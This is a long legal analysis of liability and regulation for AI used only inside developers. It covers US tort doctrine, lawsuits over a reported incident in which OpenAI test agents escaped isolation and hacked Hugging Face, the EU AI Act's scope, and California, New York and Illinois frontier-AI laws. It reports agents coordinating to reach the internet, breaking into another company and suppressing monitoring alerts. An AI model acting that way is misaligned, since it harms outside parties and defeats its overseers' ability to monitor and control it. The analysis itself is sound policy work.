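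The allegation about staff is more conventional but harder to prove. By OpenAI's account, nobody there connected its models with Hugging Face until 20 July, after the intrusion. Wilful blindness is also a demanding standard. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and misjudged it, which sounds more like carelessness than deliberate ignorance.

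Knowledge will be easier to prove against a developer that runs similar tests with similar safeguards after July 2026, because it can hardly say that it didn't know what its models might do. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so other developers have also been warned.

### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not require a sale or a customer, so it applies equally to in-house and commercial systems.

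AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for liability. A person suing for negligence must still prove a duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss that the law compensates. A company suing under the state's computer-access law must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly, because knowledge is part of the claim and not a defence to it.

The law also lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability, which may weaken it considerably. OpenAI could not argue that it owes nothing because the agents acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did. The two arguments may rest on the same facts and sound much the same to a jury, so judges will have to separate them. They could sensibly let a developer show that it took precautions against the risks it knew about, but not accept the model's unpredictability as an excuse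 when the developer already knew it was unpredictable.

### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It wants to hold OpenAI to the computer-access law, but only the owner or lessee of a computer can sue for damages under that law. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge business practices that are unfair or break another law. Private claimants cannot obtain damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST does not ask for any.

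Since 2004, a private claimant must also have lost money or property because of the practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST bases its standing on having diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve the organisation's existing mission and be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. LASST should be able to show that it had an existing mission, but as a law group it may find it harder to show which work was not preparation for suing.

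AB 316 may help LASST less than it hopes. The law applies when someone alleges that an AI system harmed the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST was harmed more indirectly, through the money it spent.

LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI, including its AI agents, from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. But OpenAI is likely to say it never knowingly did this, and if so, such an order would not have prevented the July incident. Courts are also wary of injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, because the defendant cannot tell from them what to change. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would push developers to change how they build models. An order that set conditions for testing, such as stopping a test after an unexplained escape, would do that more directly,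 though a judge might be reluctant to design one.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have followed by early December, on standing or anything else.

On 12 November, four other nonprofits brought a broader case under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Such work takes place in-house, so the case directly challenges in-house use. But the nonprofits are asking a court to stop an activity that no legislature has banned, and they will also need to show their own financial loss.

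### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran them

Nguyen and colleagues call the incident a conventional failure of safeguards and object to describing the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They would start with what managers did in the nine weeks between the first sighting in May and the final shutdown in late July.

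In a negligence case, a jury can decide whether somebody should have stopped the test on 27 June without knowing why a model attacked Hugging Face. The decision to resume on 7 July is the best evidence against OpenAI, because by then the company had found a serious security problem and could have kept the models switched off while it investigated.

But the people who made those decisions may not have known what they were risking. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier activity was, although another team had seen some of it in May. Some American courts have allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), while others have resisted doing so where the law requires a guilty state of mind. Scattered knowledge is a weaker defence to negligence, because a careful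 company would have made sure its teams shared what they knew.

Nguyen and colleagues also find no evidence that OpenAI could not control the agents. That now looks too confident. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. An investigator needs to examine both people's decision to run those agents and how the agents' behaviour affected what people could find out about them.

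Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the models' behaviour, but METR acknowledged that their report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. A negligence case would depend on both.

### Is testing such a model abnormally dangerous?

A company that blasts rock near houses is liable for the damage even if it was careful. The rule covers "abnormally dangerous" activities and does not require a sale, so it could in principle make companies strictly liable for harm from in-house AI. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court applied the idea to a pest exterminator whose poisonous gas spread into a neighbouring pharmacy and made a worker ill.

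Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors. A court weighs them together and need not find all six.

| Factor | Hacking tests on an advanced model with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or goods | Strong for intrusions, less clear for physical harm |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Limited in July, but potentially great if agents disrupted a hospital |
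| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, and probably decisive |
| Not a matter of common usage | Probably satisfied, since few organisations run such tests |
| Inappropriate to its location | Hard to apply, though an internet connection might count |
| Value to the community outweighed by the danger | Probably not satisfied, since the tests help developers choose safeguards |

Whether a claim succeeds depends heavily on how the claimant describes the activity. A claim based on using AI to write code inside a company would fail, because that use is now common and usually harmless. A claim based on testing an unreleased model's ability to attack computers would have a better chance.

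*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) makes it especially important whether care could have removed the risk. A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because the leak seemed to result from carelessness and not from a property of the chemical that made even careful transport unsafe. He reasoned that negligence law is enough where ordinary care would prevent the accident.

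This is awkward for both sides. If Nguyen and colleagues are right that conventional safeguards failed, OpenAI was probably negligent, but the activity was not abnormally dangerous. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI has said that every major AI lab has identified the problem. The more it stresses that nobody has solved it, the stronger the argument that care cannot eliminate the risk and that the developer should pay even if it was not negligent.

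Posner also saw a use for strict liability when the best way to avoid an accident is to do less of the activity, or do it elsewhere. That is a good reason to consider strict liability for these tests. A negligence court would examine how a developer ran a test, but would seldom ask whether it needed to run so many, or to run them on computers with any route to the internet. Developers might respond to strict liability by testing less, and so learn less about their models before releasing them. It would be better for them to test on isolated machines, but strict liability does not guarantee that they would.

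The doctrine would not have helped Hugging Face much. The Third Restatement limits it to activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm, and the July losses were mainly to data, security and staff time. A claim would be more promising if an in-house agent shut down medical equipment, but the court would still be extending an old rule to software, apparently for the first time.

### Investigations, state lawsuits and the Senate

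Public authorities can demand documents without first showing that they have suffered a loss. Several have opened inquiries into the incident or the wider risk.

| Authority | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an investigation on 30 September; no announced outcome |
| Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | Inquiry open in early November |
| Alabama attorney general | Sent OpenAI a subpoena in August |
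| Montana attorney general | Investigation open in early November |
| California attorney general | Issued a subpoena, then sued on 16 November; no known ruling |
| Florida attorney general | Sought a temporary injunction on 28 September; no known ruling |

The FTC is also examining Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC's main statute covers unfair and deceptive business practices. But an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and such injury is less obvious when the victim is another technology company.

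California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has brought the most developed case, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike LASST, he does not have to show that he lost money. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up its profits from the conduct.

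A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta could cite that case to argue that he need only prove OpenAI knew of the general hazard, not that anyone there knew about Hugging Face. OpenAI can reply that the paint companies promoted a product to the public, while it was running a private test. It can also argue that the safeguards it has added since July leave nothing for a court to stop.

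The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents involving a loss of control. If a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived people about safety. Although the intrusion prompted the suit, the deception claim may carry the greater financial risk, because a court may count each misleading statement to the public separately, and the penalties can add up to far more.

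Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, mainly because it had marketed ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September he asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep children off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The restriction on building models would apply to in-house work long before any release. It also goes well beyond the original complaint about marketing, and Uthmeier will have to persuade the judge that a consumer protection law can support it.

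On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators pushed for new rules imposing civil and criminal liability on companies that make or use advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress does not appear to have enacted such a law since. Law360 describes the proposed liability as being for the "misuse" of AI systems. That word fits a criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a bank better than it fits the July incident, in which OpenAI was using its models for an authorised test. Criminal liability would also normally require proof of a guilty state of mind, so prosecutors could face the same difficulty as LASST. If Congress wants to cover in-house systems, it will have to decide whether a developer is liable for failing to contain a model that nobody meant to misuse.

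## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only in-house

The lawsuits and investigations over the Hugging Face break-in all began after it happened, whereas the EU's AI Act can require a developer to assess and reduce a model's risks beforehand. But legislators never stated plainly whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. It almost certainly covers in-house AI systems used in the EU. It probably also covers the most capable in-house models used there, though that conclusion depends heavily on a recital. Most of the Act's duties probably don't apply to a model that its developer runs only outside the EU.

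### Different triggers for systems and models

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on general-purpose models.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's scope rules as they stood on 27 July 2026, including this year's amendments. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", wherever the provider is based. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Article 2(1)(b) adds deployers in the EU, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(c) adds providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used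 in the Union".

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Putting into service, defined in Article 3(11), applies only to systems, but it includes supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

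| What the developer does first | AI system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies it on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| Uses it in the EU itself | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Uses it abroad, with output used in the EU | Covered | Not mentioned |

Article 3(63) is another obstacle to covering in-house models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exclusion always applies to a model it never releases.

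Legislators added the model rules late, after critics complained that the draft did not deal with models like those behind ChatGPT, as Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) recounts. Some of the duties make sense only if other companies will build on the model, such as the duty to give those companies technical documentation. But others make just as much sense for a model that no outsider can use. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

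### Four ways to bring in-house systems within the Act

The most thorough analysis, *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), treats whether the Act covers in-house systems as an open question and tests four readings under which it would.

The most convincing argument that the Act covers in-house models relies on the words "own use" in its definition of "putting into service". A developer is a provider if it puts a system into service under its own name, wherever it is based. The system's intended purpose is whatever the developer specifies, for example in its technical documentation, so writing the company's code would qualify as one. The definition of an AI system doesn't limit who supplies the input or uses the output. An American developer that gives its Dublin staff a new in-house system has therefore put that system into service in the Union. The legislators would have had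 no reason to mention own use if, as the developer might object, nobody could "supply" something to itself.

Pistillo also considers whether in-house use could count as placing a system on the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation also counts use in a company's own business. If "commercial activity" has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer that gives its staff a system for their work has made it available commercially. This reading is strained, as Pistillo partly concedes, because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Act's definition of placing on the market also says "on the Union market", while its definition of putting into service says "in the Union", and the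 difference is presumably deliberate.

The rule on deployers is simpler. It doesn't require the system to come from another company or to have been built in the EU, so a developer's Dublin office could be the deployer of a system the developer made in California. This would impose few duties on the office, however, because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, and a coding tool is not normally one of them.

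The output rule could also cover in-house systems run outside the EU. In Pistillo's example, a developer outside the EU builds a system and runs it there to speed up its AI research, then sends the results to staff in the EU, who use them. The Act's description of outputs does not exclude those of an in-house system.

Slaughter and May explain that legislators wrote the output rule partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. The firm also quotes the Commission's transparency guidelines, which say that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the transparency duties. A developer that deliberately sends research results to its own European staff could hardly call their use incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

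### How a model could reach the market without a release

None of this directly covers general-purpose models, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to a developer of such a model only if it places the model on the market. Pistillo's best answer relies on Recital 97 and has several steps.

The models that leading developers use in-house are mostly general-purpose. Developers must connect a model to tools, data and permissions before it can do much, and doing so makes it part of an AI system. When staff in the EU begin to use that system, the developer has put it into service. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Act's duties for general-purpose models then apply alongside its duties for AI systems.

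Pistillo adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not the general-purpose models that could do more damage. In-house models are often the most capable. Pistillo cites METR, the safety organisation that investigated the July incident, which estimated that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

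A developer could object that Article 3(9) requires a model to become available on the Union market, and that Recital 97 cannot remove this requirement because a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself relies on that principle to reject a wider research exemption that the wording of Recital 109 seems to suggest. The reply to this objection is that Recital 97 only explains what counts as making a model available. That is plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

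Under the same recital, the model duties do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, but it limits the argument considerably, because connecting a model to an in-house system is not enough to trigger the duties if the system's work meets these conditions.

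However, the carve-out may not help the developers of the most capable models. The next sentence of Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which reads most naturally as an exception to the carve-out. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the leading developers' main models are well above that. A developer could still argue that no obligations are "relevant" until a model reaches the market, but on that reading the sentence would add almost nothing.

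The European Commission (2025) addressed in-house use in its July guidelines on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes, as well as offering it through an API, copying it onto a customer's computers and building it into a chatbot.

Pistillo cites that last example to support the idea that in-house use in general can amount to placing on the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the example applies only if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Commission has therefore accepted that a developer can place a model on the market without letting any outsider use it, but only under this test, which is set out in Recital 97. The guidelines do not bind courts, though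 they will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### Where research is exempt

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Much in-house AI is used for some kind of research, so a broad reading could exempt a great deal of it.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. On this reading, the developer must have made the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else, so a general-purpose model that also writes product code does not qualify. Recital 25 also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research.

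The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its manufacture is a separate category. By analogy, deliberately training a model to deceive in order to study deception safely would be scientific research, as would building a small model to reveal how such systems work internally. Research into using a company's chips more efficiently, or into repairing weaknesses in its current AI systems, would be product-oriented.

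The analogy is useful but loose. Scientists at CERN run one of the largest machines ever built, so scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific. EU data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier summary of Pistillo's analysis, accepts that the Commission may choose a wider definition of scientific research. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a later product. Even so, a company that trains a model to help it build better commercial models would struggle to show that the model's sole purpose was scientific.

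Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Under the own-use rule, a system's exemption ends when staff first put it to use. When a model's exemption ends depends on the dispute over what counts as placing a model on the market. If only a release counts, the exemption for an unreleased model might never end, but if Recital 97 applies, it ends when staff start using a system that contains the model.

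This exemption matters for the July incident because OpenAI was running tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. Their case is good if the developer had not yet used the model for anything else, but much weaker if its staff already relied on it for everyday work, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before such use.

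The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A closed test in which an agent escapes and reaches another company's servers does not obviously meet that definition, even though it has real consequences for outsiders.

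### A hiring tool, a coding model and a research model

Suppose the Munich company with the delivery carts also builds a tool to rank job applications and never sells it. The Act clearly covers the tool, because the company has put it into service for its own use in the Union. The company is both the tool's provider and its deployer. Annex III lists software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, so the company must manage the tool's risks, document how it works, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. It must also register the tool in an EU database, so the authorities will know that it exists.

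This year's amendments postponed those duties to December 2027, and a tool already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the duties for that model remain with its developer. If the Munich company had trained such a model itself, it could not rely on the exception in Recital 97, because ranking applicants affects people's rights.

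The second company is an American developer whose Dublin engineers use an unreleased model through a coding agent. The agent is an AI system in service in the Union, but it is not high-risk, so few of the duties on AI systems apply. The duties on models would matter far more. The developer has built its own model into its own system, so under Recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market unless the carve-out applies.

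The Act's coverage of a model used only in-house depends on whether the engineers' work with it is "essential" to what the developer sells, but the Act does not define the word. Where AI writes most of a developer's code, as it does at Anthropic, its use looks essential to the products that depend on that code. The developer could argue that its engineers worked without AI a few years ago and could do so again, though more slowly. That argument should fail if the model has systemic risk, because the carve-out for non-essential internal use probably doesn't apply to such models. The exemption for scientific research doesn't cover this use either, since writing product code is not scientific research.

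The hardest case is a research model that its developer uses only in California, to design better training methods. Suppose the model writes up a new method and the developer sends the report to Dublin, where engineers apply it. The output rule arguably covers the system that produced the report. But that rule does not mention general-purpose models, and Recital 97 cannot easily bring the model under the Act, because nobody has put the system into service in the Union. The developer could therefore owe some duties for the system but none of the systemic-risk duties for the model inside it.

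If the developer instead applies the method in California, trains a new model and sells that model in Europe, the Act covers the new model. It would cover the research model only if a court treated every use of the new model as a use of the research model's output, and that reading seems too broad for a court to accept.

A research agent in California might also break into a server in Paris. The harm would occur in the Union, but nobody there would be using the agent's output in any ordinary sense. If the agent copied Europeans' personal data, the Commission might say that the model had affected the rights of people in the Union and so met the Commission's test. But on that reading the break-in itself would count as placing the model on the market, and the developer could not have known beforehand that it owed any duties.

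### What signatories promise before a release

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that has not signed must still comply and show in another way that it does.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers much in-house use. In the measures that Pistillo quotes, signatories agree to assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also consider whether a model could automate AI research, which is more an in-house danger than a danger to customers.

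Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If a signatory did the same today, the Code would require it to manage the model's risks throughout those months.

Signatories also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before the model reaches the market. The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also outlines how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI. The research model in California might therefore appear in a report on one of its developer's commercial models, but the company only has to describe its plans at a high level and might not identify the research model.

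Pistillo warns that even if a developer has duties before releasing a model that the Act will cover, the Act may not cover a model with no planned release. Because the report is due before a model reaches the market, a developer that never intends to market a model could argue that no report is due. A developer that used a model in-house for two years without releasing it could then have to disclose less than one that released its model after six months.

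### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules. It can require a provider to supply information and give the Office access to a model for evaluation. It can also order the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

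The AI Office's most useful power over in-house models would be to order a company to reduce the risk, because restricting sales or withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on sale. But the Office has these powers only over providers of models that the Act covers. OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly providers of the models they sell, and must answer questions about them. They could refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model by denying that the Act covers it. A company that has released nothing could deny being a provider at all.

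The AI Office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in June (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The summer's incidents gave them their first major test. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape, as well as external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Constantin, both had already handed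 over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

On 9 October, the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel discussed loss of control, whether developers can monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement. Like questions about secure testing environments, these are largely in-house matters, so the Commission evidently considers them within its remit.

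The Commission does not appear to have declared that the Act covers a model nobody has released. Asking a provider how it contains its models commits the Commission to little, because the same safeguards may protect both released and unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. That is sensible advice for a company's lawyers, but it also shows that the Commission has settled little.

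This uncertainty also affects incident reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that OpenAI had to report the July incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. If an incident involved only an unreleased model, all the doubts about scope described above would apply. To be reportable, it would also have to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident in which an agent copied another company's confidential code but damaged nothing might not meet that definition.

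If a developer refused to answer questions about an unreleased model, the Commission could fine the developer. The developer could then challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which would have to decide whether the Act covered the model.

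## What American frontier AI laws require for internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers in-house models more clearly than EU law does. It explicitly mentions internal use and requires the largest developers to report the risks of that use to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But officials in all three states will learn about unreleased models mainly from confidential summaries that the developers write.

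### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so it covers developers whether or not they ever release the model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

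Most of the duties on internal use apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties therefore depend indirectly on sales. A laboratory that trains a powerful model with investors' money and sells nothing may have almost no revenue, in which case it would not have to report on its internal use unless it belonged to a group whose revenue exceeded the threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

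Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs. Installed software, hosted software and downloadable weights all fit that definition. A service that delivers only finished work probably does not, because the client never gets access to the model. Letting a third party use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either.

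### Which duties wait for a release

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but not for a model that stays in-house. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

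SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The definition covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its deployment.

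Even before it releases a model, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. In it, the company must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", protects unreleased model weights from theft, and handles the risk that an in-house model will get around oversight.

The second duty is to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The third duty is to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

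The fourth protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law if they have reasonable cause to do so. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other staff, such as an engineer who notices a danger, must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

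### One unreleased model, one year

Suppose a large California developer finishes training a model at the start of 2027, lets its engineers use it, and does not release it that year.

| 2027 | What happens | What the developer owes under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Engineers begin relying on the model for most of their coding | Follow its own framework for reviewing risks before extensive internal use |
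| 31 March | The first quarter ends | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 10 May | Staff discover that the model hid its activity from a monitoring tool | A report by 25 May, if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| 30 June | The second quarter ends | Another summary |
| August | A safety engineer believes the June summary wrongly left out the May episode | An anonymous internal channel for her concern, and no retaliation if she tells the attorney general |
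| 30 September | The third quarter ends | Another summary |
| October | An outside laboratory tests the model | No transparency report, because evaluation is not deployment |
| December | The year ends | A fourth summary, and a review of the framework if it has not had one that year |

People outside the company might not hear of the model during that year. The developer's framework must apply to its frontier models but does not have to list them. Cal OES would hold four summaries and perhaps an incident report, all exempt from California's public records law. If the developer released the model in February 2028, it would have to publish a transparency report then, 13 months after its engineers started relying on the model.

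The May episode would be reportable only because one kind of critical safety incident requires no injury. This kind occurs when a model uses deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The other kinds require death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

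These definitions fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. That could count as subverting OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious developer would report such an incident, but a developer could plausibly argue that it didn't have to. The incident OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents suppressed monitoring alerts at the company, fits the definitions better.

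### New York's faster reports and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

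Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first of the three laws to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
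| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Developer must register | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York requires large developers of frontier models to register even if they never release one. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and a contact person, but not its models. A large developer that develops or operates a model without filing owes $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's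 costs.

New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. This power may matter more for in-house models than anything the Act now requires. For example, the office could ask developers to name the models they use internally or describe how they tested them, without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed, requires a frontier developer's auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use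 summaries. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An auditor could therefore find that a developer never carried out the review of internal use that its framework promised. But the audit checks compliance with the framework rather than the model itself, so if the framework asks for a weak test and the developer runs it, the auditor may have nothing to object to. The audit also does not cover incident reports, which are in a separate part of the bill.

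In all three states, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so it can reduce its risk by promising less. New York's wording may limit that incentive because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. The penalties are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

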